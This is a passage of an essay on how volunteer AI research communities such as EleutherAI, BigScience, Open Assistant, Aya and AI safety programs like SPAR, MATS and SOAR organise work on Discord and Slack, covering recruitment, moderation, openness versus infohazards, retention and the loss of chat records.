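A commenter asked why the group didn't use EleutherAI's server, which then had more than 22,000 members. The founder had advertised the new server there. But EleutherAI told visitors not to bring beginner questions or requests for technical support, and the founder had not seen small projects of this kind in its channels. A member who answered the commenter thought such projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community.

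The new server's first project, which had its own channel, #algorithm-distillation-project, was to study models that learn by imitating how other systems improve. The founder expected to start in a week or two. The server's project-ideas channel already linked to Nanda's list of 200 open problems in interpretability. The founder wasn't worried about how long the server would last, and would consider it a success if even a few extra projects happened and the teams then moved to private chats.

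The best-documented result is a reading group. Its organisers put four or five papers to a vote each week, and members discussed the winner online. The group had been meeting for 22 weeks when the organisers advertised it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, and they sometimes invited authors to answer questions. The group's own page, from at least several months later, describes weekly meetings with recordings for people who missed them. The organisers also write that members have formed "fruitful partnerships" there, but they don't name a resulting project or paper. There is no report of how the algorithm distillation project ended. The server seems to have survived, since it is probably the Mech Interp Discord listed in AISafety.com's 2026 directory, which has project check-ins and reading groups.

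EleutherAI was running reading groups by early 2022. Members of its interpretability group looked for new papers and persuaded their authors to present them, and another group worked through a modified version of an introductory course on AI alignment. EleutherAI called the reading groups probably the most notable success of its alignment discussions in that period. Reading groups require much less commitment than a research project, since members can miss a month and return without holding anyone up, and an author can present for an hour without joining the server's daily conversation.

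There is much less evidence about the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* lists it as the only place to look for research collaborators, but gives no description, membership figures or projects. The page still announces application deadlines in November 2023, so the listing doesn't show that the Slack is active today, and outsiders can't easily check.

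### Should alignment research be public?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think researchers should keep certain findings to themselves. They often call these *infohazards*, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. For example, an interpretability researcher who learns how a model performs a task may also learn how to build a more capable model.

EleutherAI's public-by-default convention left decisions about sharing potentially harmful findings mainly to its members' judgement. Leahy came to want firmer rules. EleutherAI joked that he founded Conjecture partly so that he could legally force employees "to not share infohazards!" A company can put confidentiality in a contract, while volunteers who post under nicknames have usually signed nothing.

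One argument for Conjecture's approach is that publication is hard to reverse. If a member posts a dangerous result on a server with thousands of readers, a moderator can delete the message, but people who have read it will still know the result. A norm against posting such results also depends on each member recognising the danger in time, and someone a month into the field may not. Even a careful member can't ask the channel whether a result is safe to share without sharing it. A researcher at a company can show the result to two trusted colleagues first and publish it later if they see no harm.

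Belrose argued for openness in EleutherAI's retrospective. She wrote that people in alignment oppose open models and open publication because they fear that these speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, or that advances will fall into "the wrong hands". She said she understood this view but disagreed "pretty strongly", and she praised EleutherAI as by far the most transparent organisation in the field. Her own work supports her case, since she found it through a public channel. More generally, safety findings protect people only if the companies that build powerful models learn of them. People outside a closed group also can't check its results or challenge its decisions about what is dangerous.

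The sparse autoencoder work gives each side some support. Conjecture's researchers published their method, which shows that a company can share ideas even when its discussions are private. But Conjecture didn't release the code, so Cunningham and Riggs had to write their own before they could build on the work, and the error behind the diagonal stripes was found only after they had written it. Conjecture's reason for withholding the code isn't given in the posts and may have been commercial.

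In this case, secrecy on Discord would have achieved little because Bricken had already repeated the experiment at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The decision would be harder for a finding that nobody else had, especially if its discoverers could not tell whether it would help more with controlling powerful systems or with building them. Neither side can easily point to its successes in such cases, because outsiders never hear about dangerous ideas that people keep secret.

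## BigScience, Open Assistant and Aya: projects with very many volunteers

Three people did most of the work on the sparse autoencoder paper from EleutherAI's server, whereas BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, registered more than 1,200 participants. Aya, which collected instructions and answers in dozens of languages, registered nearly 3,000. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations for Open Assistant. So many people can't work in one channel, because each would have to read everyone else's messages. The organisers used Slack or Discord to recruit volunteers and keep them involved, but gave them other places to do most of the work.

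### BigScience's working groups

BigScience began with the computer, whereas EleutherAI gathered volunteers first and then waited for GPUs. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) trace the project to talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the two public bodies behind Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. Wolf and the two bodies wanted to train a model of about 100 billion parameters because companies were training most such models in private. A public grant provided the computing time.

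BigScience ran from May 2021 to July 2022. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the project's language model, also called BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The text came from 498 datasets.

BigScience divided this work among working groups, each with a few chairs. The organisers proposed ten groups at first and invited participants to suggest more, and the number eventually grew to 30. Some groups found and prepared the text, others designed or tested the model, and others studied law, ethics or the project's carbon footprint. The organisers encouraged people to join more than one group so that the groups would share information.

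Most BigScience discussion took place on Hugging Face's company Slack. Volunteers joined as guests and could see only the channels of the groups they belonged to, whereas a newcomer to EleutherAI's server could browse the whole project's conversations. BigScience's working documents were more open than its chat, because the organisers kept them in a shared Google Drive folder that everyone could read by default, though only a group's members could edit its files.

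### From a working group to the training run

Akiki and colleagues, who took part in BigScience, describe how the groups were meant to reach decisions. In outline:

1. A working group took up a question, such as how to split text into tokens, and discussed it on Slack and in comments on a shared document.
2. The group's chairs told other groups whose work the decision would affect. All the chairs also met on regular calls.
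3. Anyone affected by the decision, or with relevant expertise, could raise concerns, and the group had to address them before going ahead.
4. Contributors settled many technical details in discussions and pull requests on GitHub.
5. The engineering group dealt with the problems of training the model on Jean Zay.

Like the Apache Software Foundation, BigScience preferred written discussion over meetings and consensus over votes. But Akiki and colleagues don't trace any single technical choice from a channel discussion to the finished model, so it's hard to tell how often an objection from another group changed the training run.

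Participants working on BigScience's ethical charter alternated between live meetings and written comments, because discussions of values became emotional and were hard to conduct entirely in writing. Few people took part until there was a first draft to argue about. The organisers then used a questionnaire to adopt the final version. The questionnaire left less room for discussion but reached people who had no time for the meetings. Other groups later applied the charter's values to their own work, and the project's lawyers and ethicists produced a licence governing how people may use the model.

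Consensus was harder to reach within the computer's timetable. The training text had to be ready by a fixed date, so the groups agreed on rules for handling data, chose sources and cleaned the text in parallel as far as they could, with mixed success. Ideally, they would have finished each step before starting the next. When volunteers couldn't settle something or meet a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Two of its employees also managed the programme, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help, and they advise similar projects to pay for such managers early on.

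More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released work for 365 of them, or about 30%. Some of the others may have helped in untraced ways, such as raising a good objection on a call. The traced contributors whose residence the researchers knew lived in 38 countries. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 66 countries, which may include those of people who only registered.

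Only 24 participants answered a survey at the end. They rated communication within groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Some who joined late had trouble getting oriented because there were so many channels and groups. Most respondents wanted more steering, an earlier start or more funding. Nearly 70% said they would join a follow-up project and nobody said they wouldn't, although people who had lost interest were presumably less likely to answer.

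BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. Staying informal helped people with jobs in industry, who could often join without approval from several managers. But companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part, and the project couldn't pay its contributors or buy data licences.

BigScience could have trained a multilingual model of BLOOM's size with far fewer people. Akiki and colleagues estimate that the engineers, some of the modelling groups and a team to filter an existing collection of web text would have been enough. Including more participants gave people from other countries and professions a say in the model, and the project led to at least 16 other papers.

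### Open Assistant: conversations in small pieces

Volunteers could contribute to Open Assistant within minutes, whereas those in BigScience needed time to learn what their group was doing. Open Assistant grew out of LAION's community after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers train assistants like ChatGPT using human-written answers and human rankings of competing answers. Companies kept most of this data private, and Open Assistant's organisers wanted to create a free collection.

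*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application in which volunteers built branching conversations. One volunteer might ask how to repot a cactus, and two others might each write an answer as the assistant. Other volunteers would then ask follow-up questions about each answer, and the conversation would branch again. Others rated the messages and ranked the competing answers.

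The application gave each volunteer one of these tasks at a time, and nobody had to finish a whole conversation. If a volunteer left after ten minutes, the project kept whatever they had written and gave the next task to somebody else.

Open Assistant's volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. By the time of the paper, the dataset had 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 8,576 of them machine-generated, and 461,292 quality ratings. Many people liked writing opening questions, so the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. As a result, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were single questions that had not yet been chosen. Only 10,968 conversations were complete, and these contained about 57% of the messages.

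Checking this much text was difficult because there were few moderators. Volunteers labelled each other's messages as spam, hate speech or personal information, or rated their quality. The application automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam and sent other suspect messages to moderators. Volunteers gained points when others ranked their answers highly and could lose points when others voted their answers down. Moderators also used a "Trollboard", which ranked the users with the most complaints and negative votes, to decide whose messages to read first.

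Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that rates how offensive a text is. Deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that stayed in the dataset. They took this as evidence that the moderation worked. But even the deleted messages scored very low on average, and the researchers suggest that moderators removed many of them for other reasons, such as poor grammar or factual errors. Detoxify doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are true.

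A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the dataset, and some may have used automated tools despite the organisers' efforts to stop copied answers. The organisers announced a survey on Discord, and 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, replied. Over 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that people active on Discord at the time were more likely to respond. The survey is therefore weak evidence about volunteers who used only the website.

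Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of the contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26. English dominated because the project began among English-speaking open-source developers. Spanish came second, largely because Carlos Santana and other well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project outside the server.

The team trained assistants on the data, starting from existing models that included EleutherAI's Pythia. The team claimed that the data consistently improved the models, but one Pythia model's score on a set of standard language tests fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon, a newer and larger model, improved from 72.3 to about 74. On a programming test, the best of the team's models scored 0.20, compared with 0.72 for ChatGPT.

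### Aya and its 65 languages

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 42.8% of Open Assistant's data but only about 2% of Aya's. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, ran Aya as a year-long project and collected the data over about eight months in 2023. Volunteers wrote questions or instructions, along with suitable answers, in languages they spoke fluently. They could also improve existing examples, many of them machine translations, and review other people's edits.

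The Aya dataset has 204,114 pairs of instructions and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch and produced the rest by editing. The organisers had hoped to cover 101 languages, but some received fewer than the required 50 contributions.

Aya had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, or 110 countries according to *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper on a model trained with the data. At most about 1,600 of these users wrote or edited the released examples, and they typically worked on only a few days. This estimate comes from multiplying the dataset's 65 languages by the average of 24.75 annotators per language. It is an upper limit because it counts people who worked in two languages twice.

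The effort was also uneven across languages. Malagasy, from Madagascar, has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people produced all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did all the writing and editing. A model trained on such data may learn one person's interests and style as if they represented the whole language.

Halfway through, the organisers changed how they ranked volunteers, because they wanted to reward quality as well as quantity. Before this, a volunteer earned two points for each new example and up to three for improving an old one. The new Aya Score was:

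Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of examples the volunteer edited, and Q is the average rating other volunteers gave those edits, from 1 to 5. C is the number of new examples the volunteer wrote, and T₊ / T is the proportion of reviewed examples that others approved. For instance, a volunteer with 100 edits rated 4.5 on average would get 150 points for them, and another 160 for writing 200 new examples if reviewers approved 80%. A rating of 3 meant the edit made no noticeable difference, so a volunteer whose edits averaged 3 got no points for them.

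After the change, volunteers submitted more work and wrote longer answers. The score probably helped, but the organisers were also urging people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Longer examples weren't necessarily better, as the correlation between length and approval was only 0.27. In a separate comparison, reviewers approved about 81% of the new examples, against about 50% of those from xP3, an earlier multilingual collection.

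Peer review also depended on having enough people who spoke the language and understood the task. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, but wrote pieces of text and their continuations instead of instructions and answers. The organisers held a weekly introduction where they showed newcomers examples of good and bad work. The newcomers then tried a few tasks together and could ask for help.

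### Discord's part in Aya

Aya's Discord server had general channels for announcements, introductions and questions. It also had separate channels for each region and each of the 65 languages, so speakers of one language didn't have to search through messages about the others. Six volunteers led the regions. They recruited 84 Language Ambassadors, who found speakers of their languages, chose suitable texts and looked for problems in the data.

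Every day, a bot on the server posted the names of the ten volunteers with the most points, the totals for each region and the number of days left. This showed people working alone on the website that others were working too. Volunteers also shared songs, family recipes and pictures of the views from their home offices. All this gave unpaid people a reason to come back, and Singh and colleagues considered such contact crucial to the project's success.

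Some discussions affected the dataset. Volunteers challenged the organisers' ideas about which forms of speech were separate languages and which were dialects. Speakers of Wolof, a West African language, contributed so much that the organisers added it to their list of languages. But *Aya Model* reports that the team had to leave Wolof out of the model's training, presumably because the existing model they started from didn't support it.

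Discord also kept some people out, which was a serious problem for a project meant to reach those whom AI developers usually overlook. At first, volunteers needed a Discord account to sign in to the annotation website, but the organisers learned that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries. Registrations from several new countries jumped when they added Google accounts as an alternative. The organisers also recruited on WhatsApp, Facebook, LinkedIn and X.

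Monthly meetings were open to anyone, and the organisers recorded them for people who couldn't attend. Regional leads and ambassadors met more often to discuss which languages were falling behind and how to find more volunteers. Power cuts and poor connections ended some calls early. The 35 volunteers working on Burmese began well but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar, and the Armenian ambassador also left because of a conflict.

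### Where the work took place

The table compares the three projects. For Aya and Open Assistant, the results are the figures in their dataset papers.

| | BigScience | Open Assistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chat platform | Slack, for registered participants | Discord | Discord |
| Where volunteers did the work | Shared documents, GitHub and calls | Web application | Web application |
| Number of people | More than 1,200 registered, 365 traced to a contribution | More than 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered, at most about 1,600 in the dataset |
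| Who coordinated | Chairs of 30 groups and two paid managers | Organisers and volunteer moderators | Six regional leads and 84 ambassadors |
| Result | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | 204,114 pairs in 65 languages |

Open Assistant and Aya could take on so many volunteers because their organisers had divided the work into small, similar tasks before most of them arrived. A volunteer could translate a recipe into Tamil without knowing what anyone working in Yoruba was doing. The projects' web applications recorded who had written each contribution, sent it to a reviewer and chose the next task. Doing this in a chat channel would have been impractical, because somebody would have had to find each answer among the other messages and copy it into a dataset.

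Chat was useful for things the application couldn't handle. On Open Assistant's server, volunteers could report a bad message directly to a moderator, and the organisers could ask for survey replies. Aya's volunteers could ask an ambassador what to do when a dialect didn't fit any category. Kilcher and colleagues don't say how many volunteers joined through Discord or kept contributing because of it. Aya's evidence is better, but the bot, the new score, the gifts for active contributors and the regular meetings all served the same purpose, and nobody tested them separately.

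This arrangement gave volunteers less influence over the research than they had at EleutherAI, where they could start their own projects. Most people on the Open Assistant website filled in forms that others had designed. BigScience was between the two, since participants could start a working group but had to fit its work into a shared plan.

### How members join and become leaders

Few newcomers to a large project know in advance what they can do there. In *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) examined how people came to take part in BigScience, *The Turing Way* and the Mozilla Festival's Building Trustworthy AI Working Group. *The Turing Way* is a data science handbook written by more than 400 volunteers, and the Mozilla group runs volunteer projects each year. The researchers read public documents and interviewed community leaders, but they don't say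 how many. They also belonged to the communities or to the organisations behind them.

People usually found a community through a prominent member or a well-known host such as Hugging Face. This tends to attract people who already follow AI, so BigScience also held local events where participants catalogued language resources. Its organisers approached universities, national libraries and campaign groups early on, explained where their expertise would be useful, and arranged video calls with those interested.

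People typically joined through a mailing list, a Slack workspace or a video meeting. Ding and colleagues describe all three communities as open to anyone interested, but BigScience's Slack was invite-only, so outsiders couldn't read the discussion before deciding whether to register.

Many new members then only read or listened. The leaders considered lurking a normal, safe way to learn about a community before contributing, and Ding and colleagues argue that it should carry no stigma. The interviews can't show how many lurkers later contributed and how many were lost or bored, because the researchers didn't interview lurkers as a group.

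How easily people could start contributing depended on the project's stage. *The Turing Way* always had another page to write or correct, although GitHub confused some newcomers, who often needed an experienced member to guide them through their first change. BigScience's groups had deadlines, and a volunteer who arrived after a group had chosen its data sources had missed much of the work. Respondents to its survey complained about joining late, which fits this account.

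Members often became leaders gradually. Somebody might ask them for an opinion in a meeting, or they might look after one part of a project for so long that everyone treated it as theirs. Others were invited to lead. Hugging Face and the Alan Turing Institute, which supports *The Turing Way*, also hired people for some leadership roles. These employees could handle funding and logistics during working hours, which volunteers with other jobs could rarely do.

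Ding and colleagues conclude that such communities let more people take part in AI by lowering the barriers to entry. Their examples show that this can happen, but leaders know much more about the members who stayed and took on responsibility than about those who left. Open Assistant and Aya weren't in the study, and many of their volunteers probably never needed to take most of these steps, since they could open a website, write a few examples and leave.

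### What became of the communities

BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM in early July. Several groups continued for a while, and some participants moved to new projects, including BigCode, which trains models to write code, and BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums. In 2023 Ding and colleagues found that members were still collaborating, but less intensively. The original project had reached its goal and had no staff or legal entity of its own to sustain it.

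Open Assistant's organisers declared the project complete in late 2023 and stopped collecting conversations. They published a final dataset, which other developers can still use to train models.

Cohere renamed its research arm Cohere Labs and kept using the Aya name for later multilingual models, including Aya Expanse in 2024 and Aya Vision in 2025. Volunteers could also use the dataset for their own projects. The Malagasy ambassador planned events in 2024 where people would build voice apps for Malagasy speakers who can't read.

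## Slack workspaces of AI safety programs and remote research camps

AI safety research programs need people who will work on one project for weeks or months, whereas Open Assistant could make use of volunteers who stayed for only ten minutes. The programs' organisers therefore choose participants first and then give them a place to talk. Outsiders can usually see the list of projects and the final results, but not the messages participants exchange while working.

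BlueDot Impact mainly teaches, and its introductory course has one track on technical research and one on governance. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Communities* rates BlueDot's invite-only Slack workspace "very active". AI Safety Camp, which puts people into research teams, has also had Slack channels for its participants. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and MATS match newcomers with experienced researchers.

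### From application to final presentation

AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. The camp first invited people with some research experience to propose projects, and helped those it accepted turn their ideas into plans. It then published summaries of the projects and gave applicants until 23 November to apply. The project leads read the applications and picked their own teams, so the person who admitted a participant also directed their work.

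The projects included work other than research. One lead, Dr Waku, wanted a team to write scripts for short videos about the risk of people losing control of AI.

According to AI Safety Camp, its teams met weekly from 12 January to 19 April and planned the rest of their working hours themselves. A programmer who got stuck the day after a meeting could wait six days for the next one or write to her teammates. A team channel helps most then, because the lead can answer once for everybody.

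SPAR participants, or mentees, work with mentors who have other commitments. Mentees choose to give 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, while SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* lists 2 to 10 for mentors. The spring 2026 round lasted about 13 weeks, so a mentor at the lower limit had about 26 hours for the whole project. A weekly hour-long call would have used half of that, leaving the other half for reading drafts and answering messages.

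SPAR typically looks for mentors with research experience similar to that of a late-stage PhD student or someone who has completed MATS, so people who were recently newcomers in one program can supervise newcomers in another.

According to SPAR's *Mentor*, every project must produce midterm and final reports because the organisers want mentors and mentees to have "legible outputs". The reports also give a team a reason to sort through its messages and write down what it has found. The round ends with a Demo Day, where mentees present their work to people from AI safety organisations.

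AI Safety Camp planned to hold its 2026 presentations online between 24 and 27 April. At an earlier edition, fourteen teams presented their findings over a final weekend, and the camp published a summary from each. Some teams had since published a paper or a post, and most were still working.

MATS also makes its results public. In summer 2025 it supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors over ten weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Ten teams gave talks at a closing symposium on 22 August, and every fellow contributed to a poster session. MATS (2025) put the talks and posters in online galleries and encouraged readers to contact the fellows with questions. Readers can therefore ask about failed experiments that aren't on the posters, but they have to guess that such experiments took place.

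The programmer's team could continue after the camp. The organisers advise people not to commit at the start to working beyond the official end, but they encourage teams that work well together to keep going. If the workspace stays open, these teams can keep using their channels and refer back to earlier discussions. Former participants can also advise the next cohort there or tell each other about jobs, though it is hard to judge from outside how often they do.

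In a 2026 appeal for donations, AI Safety Camp claimed that over ten editions its participants had produced novel research, found jobs and started organisations. Donors can look up the papers and the organisations, but they can't tell how much the camp contributed, because it attracts people who already want to work in the field and some of them would have done so without it.

### The AI Alignment Slack

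The AI Alignment Slack is open to people who were rejected by a program or never applied to one. It has thousands of members, and AISafety.com lists it as the field's largest workspace. Andrei Alexandru created it. By November 2020, AI Safety Support, an Australian organisation for people starting careers in the field, was helping it grow and using it to stay in touch with these newcomers.

Researchers who work alone miss the casual conversations that people in an office have over lunch. AI Safety Support's *Enabling more feedback* describes the alternatives as limited and intimidating. A lone researcher can send someone a draft, publish a post or arrange a video call, but usually has to explain the background before getting an answer. People who don't talk regularly also lack the familiarity that can improve a discussion.

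In 2020, the Slack had two channels for following up on AI Safety Support's Discussion Days, which were online events with a talk and small-group conversations. The organisation usually held these twice a month, once at a time that suited Europe, Africa and the Americas and once at a time that suited Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. After each event, members could continue the discussion in one channel and ask the speaker questions in the other.

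Another channel was for people applying to graduate school. AI Safety Support thought that students interested in AI safety would benefit from attending the same program, and that talking to each other while applying would make this more likely. There were also channels for introductions, study partners and particular branches of the field. In *Lots of links*, a list of resources last updated in December 2024, Linsefors adds that people advertise many jobs in the #opportunities channel.

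The Slack is therefore mainly useful before a project starts, when people are looking for colleagues, advice or a job. Members did discuss research there, but none of these descriptions includes a particular finding that came from the Slack.

AI Safety Support later went on indefinite pause. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ, who ran the organisation, blamed burnout and a lack of money. The organisation had run out of money while waiting for a fund's grant decision. A few days after announcing the pause, JJ learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was also short of money.

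When someone asked under the announcement whether the Slack would continue, they were told that there was no need to close it, since moderation hadn't been "too much of a burden", but that it would be good to find a new owner. Slack gives one account holder control over a workspace's data, so the choice of owner mattered to thousands of people. The workspace stayed open, and Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory lists it as "very active".

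The AI Alignment Slack already had a channel for study partners when *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* invited people to a separate Slack where they would post reports on their progress. It was meant especially for those who had a plan but lacked motivation, weren't surrounded by others in the field, and couldn't promise to attend regular meetings. Somebody in a small group might notice when a member stops posting, but that is unlikely in a workspace of thousands like the AI Alignment Slack.

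### EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI traces its summer program to a conversation in #off-topic, a channel that it says usually contains little of value. Members were discussing the growth of research by open communities and the newcomers arriving on the server, and they decided to organise something like a hackathon at short notice and without a budget.

The program is called the Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR. "Open AI" here means research done in the open and is unrelated to the company OpenAI. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open Science* announced the first edition in July 2025, with applications open until 21 July and the program running through August.

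The organisers gathered 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart Research and elsewhere. They expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. After a review they call "somewhat chaotic", they admitted 142 people. Two projects stopped after the first week, and the others continued to the end.

| SOAR 2025 | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 500 | |
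| People admitted | 142 | At most 28% of applications |
| People still active at the end | 99 | 70% of those admitted |
| Projects that continued after week one | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Authors named on the four listed papers | 27 | Equal to 19% of those admitted |

The last rate is an upper limit for those four papers, because the authors may include project leads as well as participants. EleutherAI counts at least four papers accepted at conference workshops and a few more under submission. One is about continuing a piano piece automatically, and another is about compressing audio for language models. The third proposes a way to reduce a model's false statements, and the fourth examines how poorly models that process images understand space. For most participants who worked on a paper, it was their first. Other teams produced a Python package or a website.

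Keeping 99 of 142 unpaid beginners for a month is a good result, and it surprised the organisers. They expected a lower rate in 2026. The two projects that stopped may explain many of the 43 departures, since they had about 24 people between them if they were of average size. In that case, most participants whose project continued also stayed. But EleutherAI doesn't give the size of each team or say whether people from the two projects moved to others. It also doesn't define "active", which could mean anything from running experiments every day to answering an occasional message.

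The rates also don't measure SOAR's effect, because the organisers admitted people they expected to contribute, and many of these might have written a paper or found a research post anyway. Comparing participants with the more than 350 applicants turned away would help, particularly with those who narrowly missed a place, but the retrospective doesn't include what happened to the rejected applicants.

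The organisers wrote the account, and it relies on people who finished. Those who "made it to the end" said they were satisfied, and some said SOAR had helped them get into other programs or find work. One of them, Charles R. W., became a MATS fellow straight afterwards. He thought SOAR had made him look like an aspiring AI researcher rather than a physicist "bandwagoning to AI". He may be right about his own application, but people who left in the second week would probably have described SOAR differently.

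EleutherAI ran SOAR again in 2026, this time for five weeks. According to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, the program took place online and the organisers coordinated it through the EleutherAI Discord. The capacities listed for its 16 projects add up to between 26 and 71 places, at most half of the 142 people admitted in 2025. The organisers may have decided that smaller teams would work better, or fewer mentors may have been available. EleutherAI hasn't published how many people applied or finished.

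The time commitment varied widely. A project on models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason needed 6 hours a week and could take ten people. Two astronomy projects needed 20 to 30 hours, close to a full-time job. Anyone could apply, including people with little research experience, but nearly every project required experience with Python and several required much more technical experience.

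One of the smaller projects continued the work on sparse autoencoders from the server's interpretability channels. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI wanted one or two people to train several autoencoders on Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting point, and measure how many features they had in common. The team had to find out why two earlier studies had reached different results and write a blog post. That format suits a replication, because a careful one can be useful without being new enough for a paper.

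EleutherAI lists three papers from the 2026 edition so far, all for workshops. Two are about astronomy, and the third proposes ways to search for *inoculation prompts*, instructions that researchers use during training to control whether a model picks up traits such as flattery.

### The case for closed workspaces, and what they cost

Beginners have good reasons to prefer a small audience. A basic question in a team channel reaches a few people who want the project to succeed and will probably answer. The same question may be unwelcome on a server with thousands of members, as beginner questions were on EleutherAI's. Someone who posts a wrong result in public may also worry that an employer will find it.

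However, Phang and colleagues thought that people on EleutherAI's server spoke freely about failures even in front of strangers. Those people had chosen to work in public, often under nicknames, whereas programs admit participants under their own names. Many participants also hope to be hired by someone in the workspace. Even when the workspace is closed to the public, mentors who may later write their references can still see their mistakes.

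Mentors' limited time is a stronger argument, but it justifies restricting who can post in a channel, not who can read it. More than 500 people wanted to take part in SOAR's 12 projects, and a SPAR mentor may have only two hours a week. If every applicant could post in the project's channel, the mentor could spend those hours answering people who weren't on the team. An organiser could avoid this by letting outsiders read the channel but letting only the team post.

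Unpublished results are also a reason to restrict who can read the messages. SPAR tells mentors that they will get help with their own projects, so these messages may contain ideas that a mentor plans to build a career on. A mentor who fears that another group will publish first might keep their best project out of a public program. Some findings may also be infohazards.

This concern usually ends when a team publishes its paper, because most of its results are then public. The discussion behind the paper could help others, so organisers could ask each team at that point whether it wanted to open its channel. They would have to explain this at the start, because people write differently when they expect outsiders to read it, and some participants would refuse. Even so, a program with many teams would probably find a few that agreed.

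Keeping everything closed leads to repeated work. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and called this the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. With so many teams working for three months, several will probably run into the same faulty library or misleading test. Teams in the same workspace can warn each other if someone thinks to mention the problem. Outsiders depend on the final reports, which have limited space and tend to describe the approach that worked.

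Closed workspaces hurt rejected applicants most. Applicants whom SOAR turned away could still join EleutherAI's server, read its public channels and perhaps find another project. Applicants rejected by a program with a closed workspace can study its published projects, but only people it admitted can learn by watching how a team deals with a confusing result.

SOAR comes closest to testing whether beginners can work on a public server, and 70% of them stayed, which suggests that the setting did not drive most of them away. But people who dislike writing in public may not have applied. EleutherAI also doesn't say whether each team's channel was open to the rest of the server, though it says its work in general happens "where anyone can follow along and contribute".

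An open server doesn't guarantee that organisers pass on what they learn. EleutherAI's retrospective admits to "a number of rookie mistakes" in running the first SOAR and says the organisers have taken steps to address them, but it doesn't describe any of the mistakes. Another group planning its first summer program would probably find a list of them more useful than the testimonials. The organisers could write one in an afternoon without exposing any participant's messages.

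SPAR's midterm reports could serve a similar purpose. Teams write them after trying several approaches but before knowing which will work, so the reports are likely to include approaches that the final version leaves out. If SPAR published these reports after the projects ended, later cohorts could learn from the failures while the teams' daily conversations stayed private. Mentees might write more cautiously, but they already know the organisers will read what they submit.

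For now, much of this knowledge leaves a program when its people do. Avyukth Nilajagi's SOAR project on inoculation prompts, for example, built on exploratory work from SPAR's spring 2026 cohort, which had produced a way to estimate with few resources which prompts would be effective. The SOAR team was to test whether the method worked with more prompts and other models. According to the project description, the team would write up the results even if the method did not predict reliably. SOAR participants could start from SPAR's unfinished work because Nilajagi, who gave SPAR as an affiliation, brought it to them and had a pipeline ready to run.

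## What happens to the record: search, deletion and archives

The SPAR cohort's findings reached SOAR because Nilajagi brought them. An open server should rely less on one person to pass findings on, because newcomers can look up what earlier members wrote. Phang and colleagues listed this as a benefit of EleutherAI's "publicly accessible and searchable" discussion.

This is largely true for people who have joined the server, but much less so for those who haven't or who come looking in ten years.

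### Finding, keeping and citing a message

A researcher who doesn't know that EleutherAI once tried her idea has no reason to search its server, and a web search won't normally lead her there. Discord's plan for web-indexed channels may help her, but only if the server's administrators take part.

Since July 2025, Discord has asked people in the United Kingdom to prove their age before they enter channels marked for adults. In February 2026 it announced similar checks worldwide, then postponed them after users objected. Research channels are seldom marked for adults, so these checks probably keep few people out of them.

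Citing a message is harder than finding it. Every Discord message has its own link, but the link works only for Discord users who have joined the server. It also stops working if the author deletes the message or a moderator deletes the channel.

EleutherAI lost part of its record within weeks of starting, when Leahy deleted a channel the group no longer needed. He had told anyone who wanted to save its contents to "do so now". EleutherAI reprinted his message a year later, with the channel shown as "#deleted-channel", presumably because Discord had replaced the link with that label. Readers can no longer learn the channel's name or what people said in it.

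Leahy had good reason to tidy up a new server, and he gave more warning than Discord requires. But the decision was his, and members had a few days to notice it. An administrator could remove a project channel with five years of messages in the same way.

### Why old messages are hard to use

In early 2021 bmk fixed a crash in GPT-Neo by loading one library before the rest. EleutherAI reprinted the messages, which run to six short lines. The fifth line gives the fix, and the sixth notes that the crash happens only with one particular Python installation. Someone who searches for the error a year later will probably find the fix. But if bmk sent each line separately, as people usually do in chat, the search result won't include the note, and the searcher may rearrange working code unnecessarily.

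In a busy channel, other people's messages would come between those lines. A thread would have kept them together, but someone has to start one before the conversation gets going, when few people know which complaint will lead to a useful discovery.

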